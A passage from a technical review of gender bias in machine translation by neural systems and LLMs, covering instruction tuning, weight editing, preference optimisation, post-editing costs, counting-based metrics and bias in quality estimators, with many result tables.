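| Follow the pronoun | la bibliotecaria (right) | il bibliotecario (right) | 100% | 100% |

A coin toss for each sentence would score 25% on average.

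Their 2026 paper adds a measure of which gender a model chooses when the source sentence gives no cue. They replaced the pronouns in WinoMT with "they" and adjusted the verbs, which gives sentences like "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." Neither gender is an error in these sentences, so they only counted how often each appeared. If *M* translations have a masculine job title and *F* have a feminine one, the masculine prior bias is *M* / (*M* + *F*). They left out translations with no detectable gender.

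A model with a prior bias of 50% could still follow stereotypes. Half of the sentences that WinoMT labels by stereotype are about jobs associated with women, so a model that always followed the stereotype would also score about 50%.

### What instruction tuning changed

Manna and colleagues compared three LLMs on translation from English into Italian, all with the same design and 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 is a general model. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on single-language text and sentence pairs. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, or fine-tuning on written requests paired with good responses, here for translation tasks. The last three rows are encoder-decoder systems from the 2025 paper.

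| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | MPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% |
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 60.9% | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% |

TowerBase, which is Llama 2 with extra training on translation data, did slightly worse than Llama 2. Instruction tuning TowerBase to make TowerInstruct tripled MPA. It raised accuracy for women by 29.4 points and lowered accuracy for men by 5.5. TowerInstruct's overall accuracy and MPA were still a little below those of mBART, a much smaller system from 2020. Llama 2, TowerBase and OPUS-MT had a lower MPA than choosing gender at random would give, because they rarely used feminine forms.

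The accuracy figures for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, combined with MPA, show what happened within the 1,584 pairs.

| Result for the pair | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 13% | 12% | 37% |
| Only "he" right | 67% | 64% | 36% |
| Only "she" right | 12% | 13% | 16% |
| Neither right | 8% | 11% | 11% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs in which TowerBase had the "he" version right and the "she" version wrong. The "only 'she' right" row grew much less than it would have if instruction tuning had produced the same number of feminine forms by using them indiscriminately.

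Instruction tuning mainly weakened the masculine default, with the largest gains in jobs associated with men. TowerBase got both versions right in only about 6% of these pairs, and it never used "la meccanica" for a female mechanic. TowerInstruct got both right in about 36%. For jobs associated with women, the share rose from 19% to 37%. Reliance on stereotypes barely changed, however. TowerBase was 28.6 points more accurate on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, and the gap for TowerInstruct was 26.2 points.

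The prior bias results fit this interpretation. The masculine share was 85.3% for Llama 2, 85.6% for TowerBase and 75.2% for TowerInstruct. The TowerInstruct figure may understate its bias, because WinoMT contains many jobs associated with women. TowerInstruct's masculine share was higher, at 86%, on the TED talk sentences in *ConGA*.

Manna and colleagues also measured how much weight the models' attention heads gave to the pronoun. In the 15th layer, one head's average attention to "she" or "her" rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Its attention to the pronoun stayed at 0.04 or below when the models translated the other person in the sentence. Most of the increase came between Llama 2 and TowerBase, before instruction tuning, although the translations did not improve at that stage. Manna and colleagues suggest that TowerBase had learned to find the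 pronoun but only TowerInstruct used it. The evidence is correlational and comes only from pairs that the models translated correctly.

It is unclear which part of instruction tuning helped, because the training examples and the prompt format changed together, and TowerInstruct was prompted in the format used in its training. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a current model.

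### When tuning makes gender control worse

Fine-tuning an LLM only on sentence pairs can make it worse at following instructions about gender, as Scholz and colleagues found in the experiment with elastic weight consolidation described earlier. They told the model to give a person the opposite gender from the one in the English, to see whether it followed the instruction or the source. The original model complied 51.5% of the time in Spanish and 57.0% in German. After ordinary fine-tuning on Spanish-English pairs, it complied 17.8% of the time in Spanish and 9.2% in German, although its general Spanish translations had improved slightly.

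The effect of adding gender instructions to the training data depended on how those instructions were worded, in German as well as Spanish. In German, compliance was 83.5% when the added examples used the same wording as the test and 7.0% when they didn't. The best method that didn't add such examples kept compliance at about 39% in both languages. It pulls groups of parameters back towards their original values when an update looks harmful.

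Varying the wording of training instructions doesn't guarantee success either. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) wanted models to use gender-inclusive Polish, which names women and men explicitly where standard Polish uses the masculine for everyone. They wrote between 127 and 324 versions of each kind of translation request. Their training set had 1,728 translation examples and 23,532 proofreading examples, in which the model rewrites standard Polish inclusively.

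Tuning raised the proofreading score of the best model, the Polish LLM Bielik-11B, from an F1 of 0.4 to 59.9 on the required changes. Its translations from inclusive Polish into English also improved, from 47.6 BLEU to as much as 57.5. Translation into inclusive Polish, where the model has to produce the inclusive forms itself, got worse. Bielik reached 43.2 BLEU without tuning, when its prompt contained examples and written guidelines, but the best tuned version reached only 35.0. Wróblewska and Żuk attribute the decline to the small number of translation examples, which may have led the model to memorise narrow patterns and lose some of its earlier skill. They didn't measure gender accuracy in the translations, so some of the lower-scoring output could still be more inclusive.

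In *Linguistic Knowledge-Infused Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Garcia Estrada, Mash and colleagues (2026) add linguistic information to fine-tuning. They conclude that this can make multilingual translation fairer and more consistent about whom a sentence refers to.

### Translating "hän", "o" and "dia" into English

Gender is easier to handle when translating into English than into Polish, because the pronoun is often the only word that has to change. When the source language has a single pronoun for everyone, such as "hän" in Finnish, "o" in Turkish or "dia" in Indonesian, the model must infer the gender from the rest of the sentence or recognise that the sentence doesn't specify it.

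Zahraei and Emami divided the 3,950 sentences of the Translate-with-Care dataset into three types. In 1,567 "reasoning" sentences, the context points to one person, as in "Isabella loves sports and Ali loves music; *dia* wants to be a professional athlete." In 1,593 "bias" sentences, the context doesn't point to either person, but a stereotype might influence the choice, as in "Sally and Adam are rivals. *O* runs faster." The other 790 are "neutrality" sentences, which leave the gender open without suggesting an obvious stereotype.

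The table shows how existing systems did on the first two types. GPT-4 is the version from June 2023. An incomplete translation leaves out part of the sentence.

| System | Reasoning, right pronoun | Reasoning, incomplete | Bias, "he" | Bias, "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.3% | 0.2% | 60.2% | 22.3% |
| Google Translate | 55.5% | 0.6% | 75.3% | 19.5% |
| mBART-50 | 40.2% | 6.4% | 51.1% | 38.9% |
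| NLLB-200, 600 million parameters | 25.4% | 28.1% | 47.2% | 46.3% |
| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion parameters | 22.2% | 32.6% | 67.5% | 27.0% |

Google Translate's 55.5% is little better than guessing, since the correct answers are split almost evenly between "he" and "she". It wrote "he" in 85% of these sentences. NLLB-200 often dropped the clause containing the pronoun, although the sentences average only about 13 words. GPT-4 usually reasoned well but made mistakes when the correct answer went against a stereotype. Given an uncle who is an astronaut and an aunt who is a chef, it wrote "she" instead of "he" for the one who prepares food in zero gravity.

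In the bias sentences, the preference for men varied with the subject. For leadership, Google Translate used "he" 5.9 times as often as "she", and GPT-4 4.3 times. Even for traits that the dataset associates with women, such as kindness or an interest in cooking, they used "he" 2.8 and 1.5 times as often, respectively. These systems are old, but *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* reports the same preference in its Basque results for GPT-5.

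Zahraei and Emami's overall accuracy scores are much harder to interpret, because they counted only "one" as neutral and rejected "they", which could be plural. A system that got every reasoning sentence right but never wrote "one" would score 1,567 / 3,950, or 39.7%. GPT-4 scored 36.0%, close to that limit. It used "they" in 13% of the bias sentences, which many readers would consider a good solution.

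### Fine-tuning mBART-50 on a few thousand sentences

The same problem affects the fine-tuned mBART-50's large overall lead over GPT-4. The reasoning sentences make a fairer comparison because they have an ordinary right answer. The table gives accuracy on the test set's reasoning sentences, by source language.

| Source language | mBART-50, original | Fine-tuned on several languages | Fine-tuned on Indonesian only | GPT-4 |
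|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 46.7% | 84.8% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| Turkish | 31.5% | 78.6% | 63.4% | 84.4% |
| Indonesian | 50.6% | 81.2% | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| Finnish | 40.7% | 79.0% | 74.0% | 90.7% |
| Estonian | 41.5% | 80.6% | 71.1% | 88.4% |
| Azerbaijani | 43.6% | 71.6% | 61.5% | 82.2% |

GPT-4 is ahead in every language by 4 to 12 points, but the improvement over the original mBART-50 is still 28 to 47 points.

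The improvement also extended to languages and content that were new to the system. Neither Estonian nor Azerbaijani was in the training data, and all the training sentences used personal names, whereas most of the test sentences used titles or family roles, such as a duke and duchess. Estonian is closely related to Finnish and Azerbaijani to Turkish, which could have made the transfer easier, although the paper is inconsistent about whether Finnish was in the training data. The version trained only on Indonesian is a cleaner test because Indonesian is unrelated to the other five languages. That version improved by 18 to 33 points in those five languages.

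The likely reason is that every sentence had the same target language. mBART-50 probably learned to use context to choose English pronouns, which it could do whatever the source language. In Lee and colleagues' multilingual systems, fine-tuning on one target language similarly helped with others. Zahraei and Emami tested only English as a target language, and one with more grammatical agreement would be harder.

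General translation got worse in all six languages. BLEU fell, as mentioned earlier, and COMET scores fell by between 0.14 and 0.21. This loss isn't trivial, because the scores are on an older COMET scale on which the original system had scored between −0.42 and 0.24. One likely cause is the narrow training set of short sentences about two people. Saunders and Byrne's handcrafted sentences had the same weakness.

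### Editing the weights with 2DAMA

Model editing changes selected weights by calculation instead of training. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) uses it to remove gender stereotypes from LLMs while keeping factual gender. For example, it aims to remove the association between "salesperson" and men but keep the one between "king" and men. Its method, 2DAMA, extends DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation).

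Both methods edit the feed-forward part of a layer. After attention brings in information from other tokens, the feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately by multiplying it by large matrices. Researchers often treat these matrices as a kind of memory. For example, they turn a vector that represents "the salesperson" into one that makes "he" more probable, and 2DAMA breaks this link.

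1. The researchers give the model prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because", using 11 templates and 219 job titles that have a stereotype but no factual gender. They record the vectors that enter each feed-forward layer.
2. For each prompt, they compute the output vector that would make a gendered word such as "he" or "she" most probable.
3. They find the directions in the layer's output that vary together with these gendered vectors. These directions carry the stereotype.
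4. They repeat the procedure with 13 pairs of words that have a factual gender, such as "king" and "queen".
5. They compare the two signals in each direction, decide which directions to erase, and change the weights accordingly.

The last step uses LEACE, the erasure method described earlier, on the matrix instead of on finished vectors. If *F* is the original matrix, the new one is

$$F' = (I - W^{+} P\, W)\, F$$

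Here *W* rescales the layer's output so that it varies equally in every direction, *P* picks out the directions to erase, *W⁺* reverses the rescaling, and *I* is the identity matrix. The new matrix is the same size as the old one, so the edited model runs at the same speed. With DAMA, the researchers had to choose the number of erased directions in advance (256 or 512 per layer), but LEACE determines it from the data.

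A threshold *t* decides which directions survive. The method keeps a direction if its stereotype signal is less than *t* times its factual signal. Three invented directions show the effect:

| Stereotype signal | Factual signal | Ratio | With *t* = 0.05 | With *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | Kept | Kept |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Erased | Kept |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 6.00 | Erased | Erased |

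A low threshold therefore removes more of the stereotype, and a high one protects more factual gender.

Selective erasure is feasible because a few directions in Llama 2 13B carry most of the factual gender signal, while the stereotype signal is spread thinly over hundreds. With *t* = 0.05, 2DAMA erased 712 directions in one layer and kept 12. Across the 12 layers it edited, it removed about 99% of the stereotype signal, but it also removed 54% to 69% of the factual signal, leaving roughly a third to a half.

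### Stereotypes and factual gender in English

To test the edited models, Limisiewicz and colleagues gave them job titles that they hadn't used for the edit. They subtracted the probability of "she" from that of "he" as the next word and fitted the result, *y*, with a linear formula:

$$y = a_s\, x_s + a_f\, x_f + b$$

The word's stereotype, *x_s*, and its factual gender, *x_f*, come from human ratings on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The coefficient *a_s* measures the influence of the stereotype and should be small, while *a_f* measures the influence of factual gender and should stay large. The constant *b* is the general preference for "he". For a job with the strongest male stereotype, the fitted difference in Llama 2 13B falls from 0.244 + 0.097 = 0.341 to 0.119 + 0.023 = 0.142 after the edit.

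In the table, "without protection" means that the method erased every stereotype direction, whatever factual gender it carried. The ΔS scores are from WinoBias.

| Model | *a_s* | *a_f* | *a_s* / *a_f* | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 0.234 | 0.311 | 0.75 | 33.6 |
| Edited without protection | 0.118 | 0.171 | 0.69 | 22.9 |
| Edited with 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 0.68 | 22.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.76 | 35.0 |
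| Edited without protection | 0.098 | 0.159 | 0.62 | 26.5 |
| Edited with 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 0.58 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.79 | 36.8 |
| Edited without protection | 0.084 | 0.157 | 0.54 | 18.8 |
| Edited with 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 0.67 | 18.7 |

The edit clearly works, since it cut the influence of stereotypes by about half and ΔS by a quarter to a half. It is less clear that protecting factual gender helps. 2DAMA retained more factual gender than the unprotected edit in all three models, but it also retained more of the stereotype. A more selective edit would lower the ratio *a_s* / *a_f*, but the ratio fell only slightly in the two Llama 2 models and rose in Llama 3. Much of the difference may arise because 2DAMA makes a weaker edit.

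The models' general ability declined a little after editing. On two sets of school science questions, Llama 2 13B lost 1.4 and 0.7 points, and Llama 3 lost 3.6 and 2.0. Limisiewicz and colleagues think they may have edited too many layers of Llama 3.

### Editing a translation model

For translation, they edited ALMA-R, a version of Llama 2 13B already tuned for translation. The prompts now asked the model to translate a sentence such as "The salesperson is there", and the translation had to begin with the German "der" or "die", or its Czech equivalent. ΔG and ΔS here are differences in F1. BUG consists of natural sentences, and the COMET scores are for general text translated from English.

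| Model | WinoMT ΔS | WinoMT ΔG | BUG ΔS | BUG ΔG | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 32.5 | 86.7 |
| German, *t* = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 27.8 | 85.1 |
| German, *t* = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 7.7 | 28.4 | 85.4 |
| Czech, original | 26.3 | 2.1 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 89.7 |
| Czech, *t* = 0.05 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 88.5 |
| Czech, *t* = 1 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 88.8 |

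With the low threshold, reliance on stereotypes fell in both languages and on both tests. In German, no other gender measure got worse, but in Czech the gap between men and women on WinoMT grew from 2.1 to 14.6. This would be expected if the edit had removed some of the pronoun's influence along with the stereotype's, so that the model defaulted to masculine forms. If so, the masculine default may be hiding some of the remaining stereotypes, as in earlier experiments. Limisiewicz and colleagues do not report gender accuracy for these translations, which would have shown whether this explanation is right.

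They recommend the higher threshold for translation because languages with grammatical gender need more factual gender information. This threshold halved the WinoMT gap in Czech but reduced stereotypes less. In German, it produced a gap of 10.1 points in favour of women, larger than the original gap in favour of men.

Quality fell by 1.2 to 1.6 COMET points with the low threshold. ChrF, a score based on shared sequences of characters, fell by 3.3 points in German and 3.9 in Czech. Translations into English were almost unaffected.

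An edit made with prompts in one language also changes translations into others. German prompts lowered the Czech ΔS on WinoMT from 26.3 to 15.1, and the Russian one from 10.2 to 4.0. The stereotype signal is therefore at least partly shared between languages. But ΔG rose from 2.1 to 21.6 in Czech and from 25.7 to 31.3 in Russian. Of all the combinations that Limisiewicz and colleagues tried, only German edited with German prompts escaped an increase in ΔG. (For the ΔS of that combination, the paper gives 22.6 in one place and 14.4 in another.)

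Stereotypes about jobs may differ between countries, and the 219 job titles come from Bolukbasi and colleagues' English data. Limisiewicz and colleagues note that women made up over 70% of doctors in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 2021, compared with 36% in the United States.

### Preference optimisation

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model only on good translations, while preference optimisation trains it on a better and a worse translation of the same sentence. Such pairs are well suited to reducing gender bias because the two translations can be identical except for the gendered words. For "The mechanic said she was tired", the better German translation would use "die Mechanikerin" and the worse one "der Mechaniker".

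In the most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for a source *x* with better translation *y_w* and worse translation *y_l* is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where *p* is the probability under the model in training, *p₀* is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, β is a constant and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better translation and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to about 0.63. Changes that affect both translations equally cancel out, so the training concentrates on the difference between them.

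Preference training for general quality doesn't remove gender bias, so the preference pairs need to be about gender. ALMA-R was trained with a related method, contrastive preference optimisation, to improve its translations, but the unedited model still had a WinoMT ΔS of 30.5 in German and 26.3 in Czech.

Prompts can make very large models follow a requested gender or level of formality, but they work less well with small ones. In *Attribute-Controlled Translation with Preference Optimization*, Jauregi Unanue, Sadoughi and colleagues (2026) therefore trained smaller models on contrasting translations, some of which larger models had written. In tests on three datasets and 71 language pairs, the trained models matched the requested attribute more often and also translated better. However, the researchers' new corpus contrasts formal with informal translations, not masculine with feminine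 ones. The method also teaches a model to follow a request, so it may not change how the model translates when the user doesn't request a gender.

Other work is only proposed or falls outside translation. *ConGA* suggests using its linguist's gender annotations to build preference pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies DPO to gender bias in LLMs generally, with a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Scholz and colleagues left preference optimisation out of their comparison. They cite evidence that models forget less when they learn from their own output than from fixed examples, but the cited studies did not test whether this preserves the ability to follow instructions about gender.

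## Whether benchmark gains reach the people who use translation

Nearly all the results so far come from test sets, where a wrong article lowers a score but nobody has to correct it. *What the Harm?* measured the work of correcting translations. Its researchers translated English sentences with Google Translate and asked 88 people, 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students, to correct the output. For each translation, one person corrected it to describe a woman and another corrected it to describe a man. Every participant did some of both but never saw the same sentence twice, so neither sentence difficulty nor individual speed should explain a difference between the two kinds of correction.

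Each row of the table covers 250 sentences. "Open" means that the English doesn't give the person's gender. Times are in hours and minutes.

| Sentences and participants | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edits per 100 words, feminine | Edits per 100 words, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated, professionals | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Italian, speaker's gender open, professionals | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
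| Italian, open, professionals | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Spanish, open, professionals | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| German, open, professionals | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Italian, open, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.2 | 1.8 |

On average, feminine versions took about twice as long as masculine ones and needed about three times as many edits. The paper's figure of four times is roughly the average of the six ratios. For the professionals' open Italian sentences, the time difference was about 24 seconds per sentence. Even when the English contained a cue such as "she", feminine versions took 36% longer.

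The relative gap in time is probably overstated, because sentences that people left unchanged counted as zero. Translators still have to read those sentences, and most of the masculine ones needed no changes. The paper also reports a wider gap for students, which is true only in relative terms, since they spent 98 extra minutes on the feminine versions and the professionals spent 101. The ratio was higher for students because they corrected little besides gender, so their results are a cleaner measure of the time that gender errors add.

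### Who pays for the corrections

*What the Harm?* also estimated prices for Italian, using a common scheme in which the rate depends on the amount of editing. The translator gets 35% of the full rate of €0.09 a word for fewer than 10 edits per 100 words, and 40% for 10 to 20 edits. A text of 5,629 words would cost €202.63 in the feminine and €177.30 in the masculine. If the client pays a fixed price per word, both versions cost €177.30 and the translator isn't paid for the extra editing the feminine version needs.

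The 14% price difference depends heavily on where the threshold is set. The feminine average was 10.9 edits, just above the threshold of 10, and two of the three Italian sets would have cost the same in either gender. The extra time is much better evidence of a burden than the price difference.

### How well automatic scores predict the work

To test whether an automatic score would have revealed this burden, the researchers computed BLEU for each translation against a feminine and a masculine reference. They then compared the gap between the two scores with the gap in human effort, sentence by sentence. The correlation was −0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time. A negative correlation is expected because a higher BLEU score should mean less work, but −0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation. COMET, a neural quality score, did even worse.

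BLEU is very noisy on single sentences, so these results don't rule out a closer relationship between a system's average score and the average work it causes. The study also didn't test WinoMT accuracy. It used one translation system and no debiasing method, so it doesn't show how many minutes a 20-point gain on WinoMT would save anyone.

### What 133 papers tested

Savoldi and colleagues reviewed papers published up to the end of 2024 in the main archive of computational linguistics and found that researchers have rarely asked that kind of question.

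| Feature | Papers out of 133 |
|---|---|
| Propose a way to reduce bias | 51 |
| Work on single sentences | 118 |
| Work on text alone, without speech or images | 123 |
| Treat gender as binary | 105 |
| Use human evaluation | 40 |
| Consider gender together with another social category | 5 |

Of the 40 papers with human evaluation, 27 had people, often linguists, check a system's output. Twelve surveyed potential users, always about non-binary or neutral language, and one involved affected groups in the research itself. English-German appears in 58 papers, English-French in 47 and English-Spanish in 46. No language pair outside the 25 most common appears in more than two papers.

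This concentration hides some kinds of error. In August 2024, DeepL and Google Translate turned the Italian "un ballerino sexy" (a sexy male dancer) into the feminine German "eine sexy Tänzerin", although both languages mark gender and the dancer calls himself a boy in the same sentence. GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced kept the dancer male.

Savoldi and colleagues find no clearly best method among the 51 proposals, mainly because the methods solve different problems. Researchers usually test each method in a few languages, on a benchmark made for the problem it addresses, so the scores can't be used to rank the methods.

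They also argue against expecting a single technical fix, because there is no agreement on what an unbiased system would do, and a solution that suits one user or language community may not suit another. Usage also changes, as it has with singular "they". The argument is persuasive for ambiguous sentences and neutral forms but weaker when the source uses "she", because engineers can reasonably aim to translate such sentences correctly every time.

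### The case for artificial sentences

Savoldi and colleagues criticise the field's reliance on templates, which hardly resemble what people translate. But natural text makes it hard to tell why a system chose a gender, because two real sentences about a nurse and a mechanic differ in length, topic and grammar as well as in the job. In a template, a researcher can change one word and attribute any difference in the output to that change.

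Natural text also covers few jobs. In *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) searched more than 250,000 real texts for job titles of unspecified gender and found usable examples for only 43 of the 436 occupation groups in the international classification ISCO-08. They had an LLM write the texts instead and asked experts to discard the bad ones.

The drawback of artificial test sentences is that they can cause errors that ordinary text might not. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) combined 30 job titles with 15 adjectives in sentences like "The clever assistant finished the work." The systems used masculine forms about 90% of the time in Greek, German and Spanish for jobs held mostly by men or by both sexes, whatever the adjective. Adjectives such as "shy" and "pleasant" made masculine forms less likely only for jobs held mostly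 by women. "Stable" seemed to have the strongest effect, probably because the systems kept translating it as a building for horses.

Templates are good for finding a cause of bias, but a result from them needs checking on ordinary text before anyone counts it as a benefit to users. A sensible compromise is to edit natural sentences into matched pairs, as Currey and colleagues did with Wikipedia.

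### Counting over many translations

WinoMT scores each sentence against the one gender its pronoun requires. This doesn't work for "The actor arrived late", which has no pronoun and can be translated into French with "l'acteur" or "l'actrice". A system that always writes the masculine gets full marks whether the test accepts only the masculine or both forms. The bias is visible only in the proportions of masculine and feminine translations over many sentences.

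Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues collected 9,805 short English texts, about 22 for each occupation group, and counted the genders in their French and Greek translations. Their measure, GRAPE (Gender RAtio ProbabilitiEs), compares the share of each gender in the translations with an expected share. For the expected share, they used both the real employment shares, from European labour surveys for France and Greece, and one half, which treats equality as the standard. GRAPE leaves out translations with no clear gender, which were fewer than 15% on average. The 2026 study of Basque later used GRAPE to compare translations with employment figures.

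The masculine shares below are calculated from the published scores.

| System | Masculine share, French | Masculine share, Greek | Masculine GRAPE against French labour data | Masculine GRAPE against Greek labour data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 96% | 98% | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| M2M-100 | 97% | 98% | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| NLLB-200, 600 million parameters | 96% | 96% | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion parameters | 83% | 79% | 0.63 | 0.38 |
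| EuroLLM-1.7B (LLM) | 93% | 89% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (LLM) | 94% | 96% | 0.83 | 0.67 |

A score of 0.89 means that Google Translate used masculine forms 1.89 times as often as the makeup of the French workforce would justify. On average, a system used the same gender in every text for 293 of the 436 occupations, and only about 30 occupations had anything like a mix of genders. Most systems used masculine forms for secretaries more than 80% of the time, although over 90% of secretaries in France are women.

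The translations followed stereotypes slightly more closely than they followed the labour data, even though the stereotype ratings dated from 1975. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) had reported a similar result for Google's translations from Hungarian into English, which were closer to a survey of how Hungarians perceive jobs than to employment statistics. The paper also found bias against both genders, but much more often against women.

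Neither reference point, equal representation or the actual makeup of the workforce, determines which form is right for a particular person. If 90% of nurses are women, a system that always uses the feminine is correct for 90% of nurses. One that matches the workforce by choosing the feminine at random 90% of the time is correct for only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and one that chooses each gender at random half the time is correct for 50%. GRAPE can show that a system erases women from a profession, but a better score doesn't mean that more nurses get the right form.

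These counts also depend on a program that recognises the gender of a job title. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was right at least 98% of the time on check texts in both languages, although those texts were also LLM-written. Hackenbuchner and colleagues had less success with GPT-4o. They measured its agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For DeepL's translations, kappa was 0.85 in Greek but 0.14 in Dutch, where GPT-4o labelled job titles as masculine even though Dutch speakers use them for anyone.

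### Certain when it should be unsure

Another approach looks at the range of translations a system could have produced. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, drew 128 random translations of each WinoMT sentence and measured their variety with a form of entropy, *H*, that is low when the samples resemble one another. A good system should be consistent when the sentence contains "she" and varied when it contains "they". They summarise this as

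$$\Delta H = \frac{H_{\text{clear}} - H_{\text{ambiguous}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(H_{\text{clear}} + H_{\text{ambiguous}})}$$

which should be negative. The table shows OPUS-MT before and after hard debiasing, the method that subtracts a gender direction from word vectors.

| Target language | Gender accuracy, before | Gender accuracy, after | ΔH, before | ΔH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 68.0% | 68.1% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
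| French | 64.3% | 64.8% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ukrainian | 45.3% | 46.1% | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Russian | 48.6% | 48.4% | −0.08 | 0.08 |

The Spanish and French systems had the highest gender accuracy on sentences where the gender was clear, yet their translations varied less when the gender was ambiguous than when it was clear. Debiasing improved ΔH in French, hardly changed it in Spanish and Ukrainian, and made it worse in Russian. Accuracy on the clear sentences changed by less than a point in every case, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed these differences.

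One example shows how debiasing can go wrong. For "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair", debiasing raised the number of correct, feminine Ukrainian translations from 72 of 128 to all 128. But when "they" replaced "she", the original system translated every mechanic as a man, and the debiased one translated every mechanic as a woman. The original system would have been better for a user whose mechanic is a man. These are small, older systems, and the entropy also reflects differences in wording unrelated to gender, so the example is more convincing than small changes in the averages.

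### Quality scores that favour masculine forms

Developers increasingly rely on quality estimation, in which a program scores a translation against the source text without a human reference translation. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested 11 of these programs on pairs of human translations that differed only in gender. When the English source did not specify gender, most programs scored the masculine version higher, and most scored gender-neutral versions below gendered ones.

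Preferring the masculine is an error when the English specifies a woman, though it could be defended as convention when the English is ambiguous. When the English specified the gender, CometKiwi 22, an estimator based on a neural encoder, preferred the wrong gender in 11% of pairs, and it made 1.7 times as many errors about women as about men. When the cue to gender was in the previous sentence, giving the estimator a translation of that sentence reduced its error rate from 28% to 19%. Most of the improvement was for men, and the estimator then made almost seven times as many errors about women as about men.

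An estimator can also look fair because it rarely scores right and wrong translations differently. Mistral 7B, a small LLM prompted to give scores, showed little preference for either gender, but it gave both versions the same score in 85% of pairs.

A larger study, *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis et al., 2025), followed at WMT, the field's annual evaluation conference. It produced matching masculine and feminine translations of 8,771 of the texts about ambiguous occupations, covering 33 language pairs. All ten estimators analysed gave the two versions significantly different scores. Averaged over the estimators, the masculine versions scored higher by 15% to 18% of the score range for the ten occupations with the strongest masculine preference, which include plumbers and ships' engineers. The feminine versions scored higher for midwives, child care workers and fashion models,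 but no occupation favoured the feminine version by more than 7.2%.

These percentages are only a rough guide to the size of the bias. For one estimator the average gap was 104% of its supposed range, so the range can't cover all the individual scores. The direction of the bias is clearer, and so is the tendency for the gap to be larger in texts with a higher proportion of gendered words. This held for every estimator, although for some the relationship was very weak. A biography or a CV, where a wrong gender matters most to the person described, is likely to have many such words.

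### Choosing data and translations with a biased score

Estimators affect users when developers act on the scores. Developers often use them to discard poor sentence pairs before training. Zaranis and colleagues applied a typical threshold of 0.8 to English-Italian pairs whose masculine and feminine versions were equally good. The estimator CometKiwi 23 XXL kept 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the feminine ones. At those rates, a corpus with twice as many masculine as feminine translations would have 2.4 times as many after filtering. Since the shortage of feminine job titles is one of the main causes of bias, a filter like this could undo part of the benefit of gender-balanced data.

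Developers also use estimators to pick the best of several candidate translations. Zaranis and colleagues had TowerInstruct produce 50 candidates for each ambiguous sentence and used an estimator to choose one. Without an estimator, the output matched masculine references more often than feminine ones by 45.7 points. The gap grew to 46.8 with CometKiwi 22 and shrank to 43.5 with CometKiwi 23 XXL, while general quality rose slightly with both.

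They conclude that a biased estimator amplifies bias and a fairer one reduces it. The changes are small, however, and their own results complicate this explanation, because CometKiwi 23 XXL was fairer on sentences with a cue but had the stronger masculine preference of the two on ambiguous sentences like these. A developer would have to check the chosen translations, because an estimator's bias on matched pairs doesn't reliably predict which translations it will select.

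### Correcting the estimator

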